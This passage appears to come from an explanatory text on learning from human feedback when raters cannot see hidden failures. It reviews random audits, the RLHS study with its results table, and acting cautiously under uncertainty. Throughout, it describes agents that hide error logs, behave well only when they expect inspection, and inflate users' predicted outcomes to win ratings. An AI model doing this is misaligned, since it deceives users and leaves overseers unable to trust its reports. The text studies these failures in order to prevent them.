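Even if a system learns what a person believes, the belief may be false. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that each output was correct, and after training, more of the wrong answers in the reading task received 100% confidence. The payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities, but they suggest that a rater can be sincerely sure of something false.

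The rater could question the agent instead, for example about whether it hid any errors. Lang and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to find out what an AI system knows, which is an unsolved problem. An agent trained to look good may also give the answer that looks best. A second AI system could help the rater check, but the rater might rely on it too much.

### Revealing more evidence

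People can often get full evidence with extra effort. An engineer could restore the error log or test the servers by hand. Lang and colleagues mention research on combining a few laborious judgments based on full evidence with many easier ones based on partial evidence.

When the system's model is wrong, the share of comparisons that reveal the hidden log matters. For the system that had considered only two unbiased explanations, one comparison with the log revealed shifts the odds, on average, as much as about 50 ordinary comparisons shift them in the opposite direction. The system will tend towards the right value of −5 if at least one comparison in 50 reveals the log, but will become ever more confident in the wrong value of 10 if only one in 100 does. A developer can avoid this dependence by estimating the value of a hidden failure from the revealed cases and not letting the ordinary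 comparisons override that estimate.

The developer should choose at random which cases to reveal, because an agent that can predict when an engineer will look can behave well then and hide its failures the rest of the time. Even a complete log doesn't help a rater who can't understand it, as may happen when the output runs to 10,000 lines.

### Waiting for the consequences

Many hidden facts come out later, when the software won't start or a purchase arrives without the promised feature. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects feedback at that point. In ordinary RLHF, the person has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction too optimistic. Much of that incentive disappears if the person sees the outcome before giving feedback.

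Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. An AI model predicts what the user would do and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The simulation can be inaccurate, but as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting it. The errors can still make the reward wrong. For example, if the simulation always showed servers working, the evaluator would approve every response that hid a server failure.

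In the main test with people, 200 participants asked a shopping chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. Each participant had a requirement the product had to meet, such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

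| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although it served people much better.

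This is good evidence that feedback can improve when hidden facts are revealed, but the conditions were favourable. A language model played the users and evaluators whose feedback trained the chatbots, and people took part only in the test. The researchers had assigned the requirements, so nobody was unsure what they wanted, and a single fact determined whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of longer, more complicated decisions.

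Some failures are also never discovered. Suppose the biased rater gives a hidden failure −5 if the servers break before scoring and 10 otherwise. Its average score falls below the honest run's 5 only if more than a third of hidden failures break the servers before scoring. Seeing the outcome can also bias the rater, who may mark down an agent for a failed installation even if it made a sensible attempt and was unlucky.

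### Acting under unresolved ambiguity

If no available question can distinguish between the remaining explanations, a system can still choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them. Suppose it thinks that a hidden failure is equally likely to be worth −5 or 10, while the honest run is worth 5 either way. The honest run is the cautious choice because the hidden failure averages 2.5 and could be worth −5.

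Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask for help, as Hadfield-Menell shows. With a reliable answer, the system in this example could choose the hidden failure when it is worth 10 and the honest run otherwise, averaging 7.5 points. Asking is therefore worth up to 2.5 points. A system already certain that the hidden failure is worth 10 expects no benefit from asking, even though the true value is −5.

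Caution is most valuable where the reward functions that fit the feedback disagree. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some reward functions that fit all the feedback would lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. Modelling a rater's beliefs and then picking any reward function that fits could therefore do more harm than not modelling those beliefs at all. They recommend research on systems that act conservatively in such cases. But a system can be cautious only about possibilities it considers. After the 100 comparisons with the biased rater, the system that considered two explanations had almost no uncertainty left, so it would have hidden the error log without asking.
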